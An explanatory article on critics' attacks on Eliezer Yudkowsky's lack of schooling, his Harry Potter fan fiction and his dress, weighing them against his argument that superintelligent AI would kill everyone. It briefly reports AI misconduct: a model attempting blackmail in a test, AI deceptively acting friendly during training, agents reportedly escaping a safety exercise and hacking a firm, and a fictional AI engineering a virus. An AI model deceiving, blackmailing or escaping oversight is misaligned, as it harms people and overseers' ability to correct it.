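# Attacks on the credentials, self-education and personal presentation of people who warn of AI doom

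## Who is Eliezer Yudkowsky, and what is he warning about?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, and the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He never went to high school or college. He wrote a Harry Potter novel longer than *War and Peace*, and until recently he was known for wearing a golden top hat. Critics cite these facts against his warnings. His defenders call that ad hominem, meaning that it addresses the person making a claim rather than the claim or the reasons for it.

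### The AI doom claim

AI doom is the claim that AI much more capable than humans is likely to cause human extinction. The claim is about superintelligence, a machine that would out-think people at more or less everything, and not the chatbots most people use. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with techniques and understanding like the present ones, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kevin Roose quoted this central sentence in his September 2025 New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, which ran in India's DT Next as *DoomsdAI*.

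In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review of the book, the literary scholar Lee Konstantinou sets out the reasoning behind that sentence. A mind's abilities and its goals are separate, so a system does not become kinder as it becomes cleverer. A company can train an AI until it behaves helpfully, but that does not show what the AI will pursue once it has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped human appetites in one environment but did not control how people acted on them in another. More resources and less human interference would help an AI achieve whatever goals it ends up with, so it has a reason to seek both. Humans would then lose to something smarter than they are, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how. Their book includes a short story about an AI called Sable that engineers a cancer-causing virus, and they say that only the story's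 ending is a prediction.

Alignment is the task of giving an AI goals that are safe for people. Yudkowsky expects humanity to fail at it, and a reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, observed that his pessimism has not changed since 2022, though much else in AI has. He wants an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligent AI.

He is unusually confident of disaster, even among people who worry about AI. He told Roose at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him, and Konstantinou gives Soares's figure as above 95%. Roose's own estimate of an AI catastrophe is 5% to 10%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 25%, though his figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Yudkowsky has also told Roose that people should stop making up these numbers. In April 2026, The Philadelphia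 Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* said that "most AI experts in academia and industry" see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, but it gave no count.

### Schooling, MIRI and LessWrong

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago. He left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems and did not go back. By Roose's account, he read science fiction, taught himself computer science and got involved online with the Extropians, a group of far-out futurists.

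Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about the Singularity, a future moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to follow. In 1998 he wrote, in a passage Konstantinou quotes, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met him as a teenager, told Roose that Yudkowsky seemed to think he was the only person on the planet smart enough to build a machine with general intelligence. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, in the hope of bringing the Singularity about. He later came to think that a superintelligence would kill everyone by default unless somebody first solved the problem of its goals, and in 2005 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on what he called "friendly AI". As he learned more, he grew less confident that anyone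 could build it.

Yudkowsky has no degree and works at an institute he founded. His academic publications include two chapters in a 2008 Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks and a 2014 chapter on the ethics of AI, written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a Cambridge handbook. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his proposals in their undergraduate textbook on AI.

Most of Yudkowsky's readers found him through his blog posts and fiction. From 2006 he wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 he launched LessWrong. His several hundred essays on how to think, which readers call the Sequences, became the founding texts of the rationalist community, a movement of people who study probability and cognitive biases to reason better and act more effectively. In 2010 he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*,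 a fan fiction serial of about 660,000 words meant to teach the same lessons. Roose writes that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit, a little sheepishly, that it inspired their choice of career.

Also in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the London start-up DeepMind, to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg were speaking at the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky organised, and they met Thiel at a cocktail party in his townhouse. Konstantinou reports that Thiel put in $2.25 million, becoming DeepMind's first major investor, and that Google later bought the company for somewhere between $400 million and $650 million. Legg had first taken superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk.

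### From forum to television

For two decades, Yudkowsky's audience was mostly people who already cared about AI risk. In 2022 he told them that humanity would not solve alignment and that he and MIRI would now aim for "death with dignity". Some readers thought it was an April Fools' joke. After ChatGPT came out late that year, many more people wanted to hear about AI.

Yudkowsky first reached a wide audience through podcasts. On 20 February 2023 the cryptocurrency show Bankless released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which its hosts had planned as an episode on AI. At the end of March he published an essay in TIME magazine. A group of public figures had just called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems, and Yudkowsky answered that six months was far too short. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and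 wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Roose later paraphrased this as a proposal to bomb nations that break an international agreement. Yudkowsky's essay went further, because it described striking a country outside the agreement. A reporter raised the essay at a White House press briefing within days of its publication.

Lex Fridman's interview with Yudkowsky, *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* (2023), came out on 30 March and lasts well over three hours. When asked near the end for advice to young people, he said, "Don't expect it to be a long life." Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why AI will kill us* (2023), a four-hour conversation with him, followed on 6 April. On 11 July, TED released his eleven-minute talk, *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023). TIME named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI that year.

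Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to reach people who would never sit through four hours of argument. Soares joked to Roose that Yudkowsky had written 300% of the book and he himself negative 200%. MIRI's post *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), published on 16 September 2025, offered reading groups discussion questions and help, possibly including free copies. The book became a New York Times bestseller. In an anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) listed admirers as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and recalled that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress that January. Yudkowsky told Roose that he would count the book a success if it had something to do with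 an effective treaty, and that anything else was "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

In 2026 he appeared in a cinema documentary and in a senator's video. The documentary, Focus Features' *The AI Doc* (2026), was released in the US on 27 March and follows an expectant father who is trying to understand AI. Apple TV's *The AI Doc* (2026) page lists Yudkowsky in the cast with Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so audiences saw him as an equal of the men who run the companies he wants to close.

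The senator was Bernie Sanders of Vermont. On 4 February his office announced, in *Sanders to Meet with AI Leaders in California*, that he would travel there to question people in the field. In a speech at Stanford University after the meetings, he said that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about what was coming, Gambino reported in The Guardian's *'Slow this thing down'*. On 4 March Sanders posted a video of experts, including Yudkowsky, answering his question about whether humanity was in danger. Six months later, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He said that company leaders admit they are losing control of their own technology, and that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped a safety exercise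 and hacked another firm. It is unclear how much Yudkowsky influenced his decision.

### Why the messenger matters

Altman wrote in a post of 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything a human mind can. Altman said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind raise money when AGI was not a respectable subject, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Roose adds that Altman has suggested Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

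It is hard to know how seriously Altman meant this. Konstantinou calls the remark a quip, and Altman was obviously being mischievous in thanking Yudkowsky for speeding up something Yudkowsky wants stopped. The claim about DeepMind matches what others have reported about Thiel's investment. The claim about OpenAI rests on Altman's word, though as a co-founder he was in a position to know. Even taken at face value, the tribute is evidence that Yudkowsky has been influential, not that he is right.

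His opponents find him just as hard to avoid. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wanted to answer critics who tell them that their work will destroy the world. They wrote that the AI safety community has no standard text making that argument, but that "it does have a central figure: Eliezer Yudkowsky", so they treated his book as the closest thing to one.

The general public has even less information to judge by. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told the Inquirer's reporter that people rank extinction lowest among their worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Campaigners have responded by looking for people the public already trusts. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established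 YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who is also in *The AI Doc*, opens conversations with strangers in bars by saying he thinks we might all die. He advised a room of video makers in Berkeley to leave out technical vocabulary because "no one will understand you".

Someone who hears that from a stranger in a bar, or watches eleven minutes of TED, has not heard enough to assess the reasoning about training and goals. They can defer, adopting the view without judging the reasons because they trust the person who holds it, or they can reject it because the person does not seem trustworthy. Either way, they need to know who is talking. Yudkowsky has no degree or ordinary job title, so whoever introduces him chooses how to describe him, and the following descriptions all have some basis in fact. TED presented him as a decision theorist. Fridman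 called him a "researcher, writer, and philosopher", and his British publisher called him "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment" on Penguin's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gyges (2026) calls him "a fan fiction author" in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, a hostile newsletter piece that reproduces Sanders's video post.

Yudkowsky is no longer the only person publicly arguing for AI doom. Duncan (2026), in the critical essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, published in September, supposes that anyone who had recently started worrying did so because of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on the 8th of that month. This is a guess, but if it is right, the new audience also met the argument through one man's story, this time that of an insider who had spent three years helping to build the models.

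A reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* declined to discuss the author because, with a claim like this, "the only question that matters" is whether it is correct. Yudkowsky also thinks rational people should care about ideas and not personalities, so he at first refused to let Roose profile him. He later agreed, partly because he hoped that talking about his fears might persuade people.

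## What do critics make of his schooling and his fan fiction?

Other reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were more willing than The Argument's reviewer to discuss Yudkowsky himself. Several mentioned his education or his Harry Potter novel, either in addition to or instead of objecting to his reasoning.

Critics of his education say that he has no degree, that his ideas have not gone through academic review, or that he does not understand modern machine learning, which means building systems that learn from data. People often switch between these complaints, but each needs its own evidence, because a programmer who never finished school may know far more about machine learning than a physicist with a doctorate.

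### The missing degree

Nobody disputes that he has no degree. In a single sentence, Time reported that he had attended neither high school nor college and called him one of the founders of AI alignment. The label "high school dropout" is imprecise, because he never enrolled in high school.

Accounts differ on when Yudkowsky left school. According to DT Next, he left after eighth grade, which American children usually finish at 13 or 14. Watkins (2025), drawing on Yudkowsky's autobiography in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a New Statesman essay of 28 October, writes that he burned out at 11 and could not carry on at an ordinary school. Both could be right if his troubles began a couple of years before he left. Watkins adds that Yudkowsky takes great pains to present himself as "an extremely clever boy", which invites the reader to picture a prodigy who never grew up. The science writer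 Adam Becker makes a similar criticism in Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, a video conversation about the book, which he thinks reads like the work of a precocious teenager who never outgrew his worst habits.

The sharpest phrase about Yudkowsky's self-education came from Horgan, who enjoyed his writing. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for Scientific American's blog network from around 2016, Horgan wrote that Yudkowsky's writings exude "the arrogance of the autodidact, edges undulled by formal education". An autodidact is a self-taught person. Horgan immediately added "that's part of his charm", and he called Yudkowsky funny, fresh and provocative. Quoting the phrase without this praise makes his description sound like an accusation. Horgan also credited one of Yudkowsky's essays with helping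 him understand Bayes's theorem, the rule for adjusting a belief in light of new evidence, or at least with giving him the illusion that he understood it.

Someone who teaches himself can avoid the examiners and unwanted subjects that a student has to face, and may end up original and overconfident. Yudkowsky once put his chance of dying by AI at 99.5%, so it is reasonable to check for overconfidence by examining his reasons for that number. Formal education is no sure protection against overconfidence, though. Horgan's other example of a smart person who believes preposterous things was Francis Collins, the geneticist who then ran the US National Institutes of Health and who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

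Yudkowsky does not think he missed much by not going to college. He told Horgan that college "has mostly become a positional good", meaning one that people want because it puts them ahead of others. He credited this view to economists, but he has a personal stake in it.

He has no degree, but he does have academic publications. The list is short for a 25-year career but longer than his critics tend to acknowledge. Besides his Oxford and Cambridge chapters, it includes a 2007 chapter in a Springer volume on artificial general intelligence, a 2011 conference paper on the complexity of human values and a 2012 chapter on friendly AI. Two later papers come from workshops of AAAI, a large academic society for AI. In "Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem" (2014), he and five colleagues used a theorem of mathematical logic to show how programs that can read each other's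 code could cooperate where ordinary players would betray one another. In "Corrigibility" (2015), he, Soares and others asked how to design an AI that does not resist being corrected or switched off.

Russell and Norvig present his ideas as worth a student's time and open to challenge in the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,500 universities were using in 2023. They summarise his 2008 proposal for friendly AI, in which designers build in a desire not to harm humans from the start, while expecting that their designs will have flaws and that the machine will change as it learns. They also raise an objection to the idea that AI could improve itself explosively. Mathematicians have found limits on how efficiently any algorithm can solve certain problems, and strong enough limits would rule out such an explosion.

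All of this work is theory. The list includes no experiments in which he trained a neural network and measured what it did, and such experiments make up much of current AI research.

### The complaint about peer review

In peer review, specialists read a paper before a journal publishes it and can demand changes or reject it. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, gave one of the clearer defences of using this standard against him. The commenter argued that an idea's origin does affect whether people should believe it, since otherwise peer review would be pointless, and that most scientists would want far more review than Yudkowsky's ideas had received before entertaining such a transformative claim. The commenter added that academic training forces people to learn beyond their own interests, but conceded that all this was a rule of thumb that in theory nobody should need.

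The commenter made the same complaint, to a lesser degree, about Nick Bostrom, who has a doctorate in philosophy and was then a professor at Oxford. Since the objection was that both men's ideas lacked review, it cannot have been about a missing diploma.

Another reader answered that the rule might help someone who knew nothing about the content of their writings, but he had read them. The commenter replied that he had read them too, and had a low opinion of their grasp of AI and software engineering. He was now judging the work himself rather than inferring anything from the absence of reviewers. That criticism would count against the ideas even if journals had published them.

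Some of Yudkowsky's work has had some form of review. Editors chose his chapters and workshop organisers accepted his papers, though workshops usually apply a lighter check than journals or main conferences. The complaint that his work has escaped review fits his argument for AI doom much better, since he made it in blog posts, interviews and a book for the general public. He referred Horgan to an "old informal paper" of his own, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", on whether an AI could improve itself explosively, and said it was "unfortunately probably still the best source out there".

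Referees might have improved the argument. Karpf complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence and dismiss the problem, and says that authors who skip this step build "intellectual sandcastles" and believe they have poured concrete. A referee would probably have sent the manuscript back with the same complaint. Referees can also ask for missing steps and answers to known objections, but they could not have tested whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, because no such machine exists.

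### The complaint about competence

Yudkowsky's competence in machine learning matters more than his lack of a degree or peer review, because his central claim is about what present training methods would produce. If he misunderstands those methods, the claim is doubtful.

In an exchange about donations to MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, one commenter argued roughly that Yudkowsky overrates himself. The commenter said that Yudkowsky thinks he is by far the most capable person working on alignment, and that because it has been his life's work, he has had ample time to learn deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's chatbots. Yet, according to the commenter, he struggles with its basic concepts and with the usual meanings of its terms. The commenter concluded that the public need not care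 whether such a person changes his mind.

A MIRI employee answered that the responsible way to defer is to look at the balance of expert opinion, and that experts are fairly split. He wrote that plenty of respected researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky still think him worth hearing, and mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The commenter replied that Hinton shares the worry about extinction but that this is different from vouching for Yudkowsky's technical grasp, and asked for the name of any leading deep-learning expert who had done so. The distinction is fair, because someone can be right about a danger without being competent to analyse it.

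Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has made a broader version of the charge. In 2023 he called people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers", and he said it was a "simple fact" that people terrified of AGI are rarely the ones who build AI models. Yudkowsky builds none, but the generalisation was already shaky, since Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the danger and Yoshua Bengio published an essay on rogue AIs the same month. It looks weaker still now that Jacob Coxon, who helped build Anthropic's models, has resigned from the company. In his farewell note, which Duncan quotes, he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

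One LessWrong reader criticized Yudkowsky for telling an interviewer that the person who disagreed with him and held "a coherent technical view" was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of his co-authors on the 2014 paper. The reader asked why anyone should take the word of a man who argues mostly in prose and by analogy that François Chollet has no coherent view. Chollet created Keras, a widely used software library for deep learning, and ARC, a set of puzzles meant to expose what such systems cannot do. The reader also complained that Yudkowsky could not pronounce Chollet's name, and took this as a sign that he did not bother with his opponents.

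Yudkowsky had published an essay in 2017 answering Chollet's argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had found Chollet's certainty unwarranted too. When others pointed out Yudkowsky's essay, the reader partly withdrew the complaint about engagement but kept a better one, that Yudkowsky's confidence also goes beyond what his kind of argument can support. That objection doesn't depend on his schooling or his French. Chollet had overclaimed as well, despite his real expertise.

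Another LessWrong reader objected to Yudkowsky's repeated statement that people have no idea what goes on inside AI systems, since researchers have worked out how parts of some networks operate. Someone replied that it was hard to think of any other technology that its makers understand so little. Taken literally, "no idea" is false, and he could say "very little" without weakening his argument. In *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), an otherwise scathing review for The Spectator, James Ball says Yudkowsky and Soares's book deftly explains both how current models work and that no one fully understands their reasoning. Ball is a journalist, so his praise is good evidence that they can explain the subject to a layman, but only weak evidence that they understand it more deeply.

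Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, raise a more technical objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that much depends on the comparison between training an AI and evolution. Developers train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures how wrong the output is and nudges each of the network's internal numbers in the direction that reduces the error. Evolution is much blunter because it can act only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. The founders argue that evolution's failure to fix exactly what humans want is therefore unsurprising, and tells us little about a procedure that can adjust everything in the network. They think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel. Someone raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will quite reliably consider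 it immoral too.

This objection weakens the comparison with evolution but does not remove the worry, because developers who can adjust every number can still reward only the behaviour they see. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly in training but very differently elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, who might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone. But people have long experience of colleagues, who are built much like them, and very little of AIs more capable than humans.

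None of this suggests that Yudkowsky has misunderstood gradient descent. Both sides agree that it works by repeated small adjustments, but they disagree about how much control those adjustments give a developer. He does lack practical experience with the method. For years he was sceptical of neural networks, as was much of the field, and he has since admitted that this was a mistake. A MIRI employee maintains that he was always fairly agnostic about how anyone would build advanced AI. Either way, his understanding of deep learning comes from reading and argument, so someone who trains models every day has good reason to trust their own sense of what models do over his.

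### The fan fiction as a label

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is fan fiction, an amateur story that uses another author's characters and world. Yudkowsky published its 122 chapters online between 2010 and 2015. In his version, an Oxford professor has raised Harry on science, and the boy treats Hogwarts as a research problem.

Yudkowsky chose fiction because, as he told Horgan, "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience". He can explain a proof of Bayes's rule with diagrams, but if he wants readers to feel what it is like to reason that way, he has to write a character who does it. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalls worrying that two years of blogging had not taught his readers enough real skill. He began the story in his off hours, while a non-fiction book on rationality was going badly. By the start of 2014, he writes, the story had more reviews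 than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on FanFiction.Net and at least 15 million page views. He also admits that he had read only the first three of Rowling's novels properly and relied on the films and a fan wiki for much of the rest.

Some critics use the fan fiction to label its author. Ball writes "Harry Potter fanfiction – yes, really", leaving the reader to draw a mocking conclusion that he does not spell out. He adds that the story inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse, and an activist known as Ziz, whose followers are accused of several killings. But a story with millions of readers will have some who do terrible things. Their actions would count against the author only if they took their worst ideas from the book, and Ball does not try to show that they did. Even if he had shown it, that would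 not be evidence about what AI will do.

Watkins goes further, writing that Yudkowsky "is not a serious person" and that "treating him as a serious person is to everyone's detriment". His evidence includes the exact word count of the Harry Potter novel and a later work that Yudkowsky himself described as a "1.8M-word BDSM decision theory D&D fic". Watkins's theory is that Yudkowsky is really writing about death. He quotes Yudkowsky's eulogy for his brother Yehuda, who died in 2004 aged 19, and finds it moving. This reading is humane and may be correct about Yudkowsky. But Watkins also writes that he cannot say whether AI will one day kill us all, which is the only claim in the book that would matter to someone who has never heard of its author.

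Yudkowsky had answered this kind of reading years earlier. Horgan said he had called the Singularity an escapist fantasy and asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky said. He pointed out that some people will be escapists whatever the truth about computer science, so you learn very little about it from finding one. He compared the mistake to disbelieving in closet goblins because only childish people believe in them, instead of opening the closet to look. Replies like Horgan's and Watkins's may not always be fallacies, but the gap in the reasoning here is plain.

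In his conversation with Karpf, Becker imagines a better world in which Yudkowsky "just becomes the mid-grade scifi author he clearly wants to be". Friends have made similar jokes. Konstantinou quotes Scott Alexander, a leading rationalist blogger, lamenting on LessWrong that humanity's future was in the hands of "a guy who writes crossover fan-fiction". The joke depends on Alexander's belief that the cause was important.

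Duncan's complaint that the novel is "a recruiting pipeline" is more useful, and Yudkowsky's own notes support it. In *Author's Note 119*, posted on 10 March as the story was ending, Yudkowsky (2015) asked readers to nominate it for a Hugo, a major science-fiction award, and to put him in touch with J. K. Rowling. He also told them that MIRI was looking for an executive and for "competent mathematicians". He later listed among the book's successes that a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come to MIRI's workshops. An outsider can reasonably conclude that some of the people who agree with Yudkowsky liked him before they heard his arguments, and should give their agreement slightly less weight. This doesn't apply to people who reached the same view another way.

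### Two arguments about storytelling

Critics can also take the fiction seriously as a clue to how Yudkowsky argues. Konstantinou says he would not have bothered to write his review "if I thought dismissing them was advisable", though its subtitle, "AI doomerism as fan fiction", looks like another sneer. He finds it hard to say whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right. By fan fiction he means something larger than the Harry Potter novel. He means a vision of the future that Yudkowsky elaborated in public until powerful people in Silicon Valley adopted its vocabulary and began spending hundreds of billions of dollars inside it. He calls this a nightmare, and suggests that ordinary citizens respond by imagining and arguing for their own futures, which would also be fan fiction in his sense.

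Konstantinou draws a real objection from his training as a literary scholar. He says the AI in the book is meant to be utterly alien, but Yudkowsky and Soares have written it as a rapacious Silicon Valley billionaire. An AI with almost any goal has some reason to want more power. They infer from this that it would grab as much power as it can get, and Konstantinou thinks the characterisation hides the gap between the two claims. "My desire to cross the street does not compel me to conquer the city", he writes, even if conquering it would make the crossing slightly easier.

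The example works for goals that a person can finish, such as crossing the street. A system whose goal is to get as much as possible of something, or to become ever more certain of keeping what it has, would never finish. So Konstantinou has found a step that needs defending, which is that training will produce open-ended goals. A critic could have made this point without knowing that Yudkowsky writes fiction, but knowing this helped Konstantinou find it.

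Barnett and colleagues object that the book uses stories in place of evidence. They note that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that one of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. In the chapter that gives the main reason for expecting AIs to want the wrong things, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about an invented company training an AI called Mink, but "effectively zero empirical research". Ball noticed that in one parable after another, sceptics scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly. The author decides who dies in a parable, so these deaths don't show whether real sceptics are wrong.

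Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence in an online appendix, including Anthropic's Claude attempting blackmail in a test and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human vices, since Hitler was human, and so count against the idea that AIs have alien motives. This reply is clever but not very reassuring. As one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be a disaster.

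The more serious charge in their title is the word "unfalsifiable". If a theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent machines, nobody can test it until it is too late. Barnett and colleagues say that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Another forum reader called it silly to answer a logical argument by saying that there is no empirical evidence, because the dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. Both have a point. Chatbots too weak to overthrow anybody would behave much the same whether Yudkowsky was right or wrong, so their good conduct is weak evidence against him. But his argument has premises about what training does to a network's goals, and logic alone can't establish them. He should tell readers what to expect from today's systems if he is right, and what to expect if he is wrong.

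His own earlier standards support the complaint about stories. When Horgan asked whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg, he objected to the word "cyborg". Every added detail makes a story less probable, he explained, because more things have to be true at once, but it can also make the story sound more plausible. He described a 1982 experiment in which one group of experts at a forecasting congress estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a breakdown in diplomatic relations, and another group estimated the probability of the breakdown alone. The first group gave the higher probability. Serious futurists weigh each claim separately, he said, and do not go about "making up a wonderful vivid story". The story of Sable and its cancer-causing virus is vivid too. He and Soares do warn that only its ending is a prediction, but the experts in 1982 made their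 error despite knowing probability theory. He also told Horgan that fiction conveys experience, while non-fiction conveys knowledge. If so, the Sable story can show readers what losing to an AI would feel like, but not how likely it is.

### Hero licensing

Yudkowsky's fullest reply to people who doubt his standing is *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue he largely wrote in 2014 and published in 2017. In it, his younger self is typing the Harry Potter story in a park in 2010 when a stranger called Pat Modesto asks why he thinks it will be any good. A masked visitor, who is Yudkowsky from 2014, then describes how popular the story will become, and the younger Yudkowsky gives himself a 10% chance of doing that well.

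Pat, who knows the world of Harry Potter fan fiction, is appalled and thinks even 0.1% would be generous. He asks what Yudkowsky has already written that could justify 10%. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He has said he means to attempt something above his social standing, and Pat wants proof that he already has that standing. Pat replies: "Ad hominem; you haven't answered my question." Pat later supports his own figure with arithmetic. Of 500,000 stories on the main site, perhaps 5,000 are serious competition. Yudkowsky might reach the top tenth of those if he tried hard, which would give him one chance in 500 of being the best. Pat halves this to 0.1% to allow for better stories on other sites.

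The masked visitor attributes Pat's reaction to an instinct for policing status. Most people feel that you need a certain rank before you may try for a higher one. They can keep the ranking intact only by assuming that the people at the top have left nothing important undone. Before 1905, Einstein was a patent examiner without a doctorate, and anyone judging him by his CV would have told him to stop.

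A second critic, Maude Stevens, makes this assumption about AI. She says first that other researchers must already be working on the alignment problem, then that funders must have studied it and found it unimportant, and finally that they must have decided to wait until AI is more advanced. Yudkowsky asks where the papers with these conclusions are. This is his best point, because someone who dismisses an outsider on the grounds that experts are surely handling the problem should be able to name those experts, and in 2010 very few people were working on it. The point has less force in 2026, when AI companies employ whole teams on alignment and an outsider can be compared with those specialists.

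Any crank can use the hero licence as a general defence, though. A man who has read three popular books on physics and thinks he has refuted Einstein can also say that his critics care only about status. Yudkowsky knows this and has Pat bring up such a man. Yudkowsky's younger self answers that physics is different from writing novels, because there is one true law to find and you need "an extraordinarily specific key" for "this extraordinarily specific lock". Nobody can realistically find that law without working alongside other physicists, he says, but many different novels could succeed, so an outsider has a chance.

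That answer defends Yudkowsky's fiction but weakens his credentials as an alignment researcher. Later in the same dialogue, his younger self describes alignment as an abstract and tightly constrained task, with many requirements to satisfy at once and little room for error, and says it is harder than writing the fan fiction. By his own test, alignment resembles physics, and the success of the Harry Potter story is no evidence that he can do it. He can fairly reply that he has not worked alone, since MIRI employs other researchers and his later papers have co-authors. He can also say that raising an alarm takes less expertise than solving the problem, as a tenant can smell gas without knowing how to mend a boiler. But anyone who puts the chance of disaster at 99.5% is claiming to know a good deal about the problem.

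The forecast in the dialogue is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky says at the start that the conversation never took place, and he wrote it after the story had succeeded. He gave his younger self the 10% estimate in hindsight, and he also wrote the critics' lines. The masked visitor's theory about status is weak too, because it explains what Pat and Maude believe by what is wrong with them, which is very close to the method Yudkowsky told Horgan never works.

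Pat also asks about people who ignore economists and confidently predict runaway inflation. Yudkowsky doubts they have any reliable remedy short of learning economics themselves, and he recommends a textbook. He does not think they should simply be more modest, because some academic fields deserve more trust than others and people can't work out which ones by being modest. Learning the subject would also work for AI, but few of the people he now hopes to persuade will do it.

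## What do critics make of his clothes and his manner?

Critics have mocked Yudkowsky's clothes, his facial expressions and his way of talking, which some of them hear as impatient or arrogant. His appearance is easier to judge than his argument, which takes some study. The critics may be making any of three separate complaints: that he looks odd, that looking odd loses him listeners, or that it is a reason to disbelieve what he says about AI. Some of the people who most want him to dress differently share his fears about AI.

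### The fedora and the golden hat

Yudkowsky wore a fedora for interviews in 2023. By the early 2010s, the hat had become an internet joke about awkward young men who are proud of their intelligence, often loudly atheist, and gallant to women in a way women dislike. Viewers who knew the joke took Yudkowsky for this type before he spoke, but the hat had no such association for other viewers.

*Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), a New Yorker article, covers the Bay Area circles that fear AI and the rival ones that want to speed it up. It introduces Yudkowsky as the former employer of the researcher Katja Grace and describes him as "a bearded guy with a fedora, a petulant demeanor" and a 99% estimate of doom. A photograph can confirm the beard and the fedora, but "petulant" is Marantz's own judgement, and the sentence gives no example. Because the estimate comes last in the list, it reads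 like one more eccentricity.

Sympathetic readers did not take the article as an attack. The person who started *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, a thread about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it honest, balanced and even funny, and thought it showed AI safety in a good light. Paul Crowley, who appears in the article, was less happy, and complained mainly that it dealt with the people and not their ideas.

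Yudkowsky later began wearing a sparkly golden hat, which some people call a top hat and others a fedora. It is eye-catching, which gives picture editors a reason to choose photos of him wearing it.

### Impatience, gloom and arrogance

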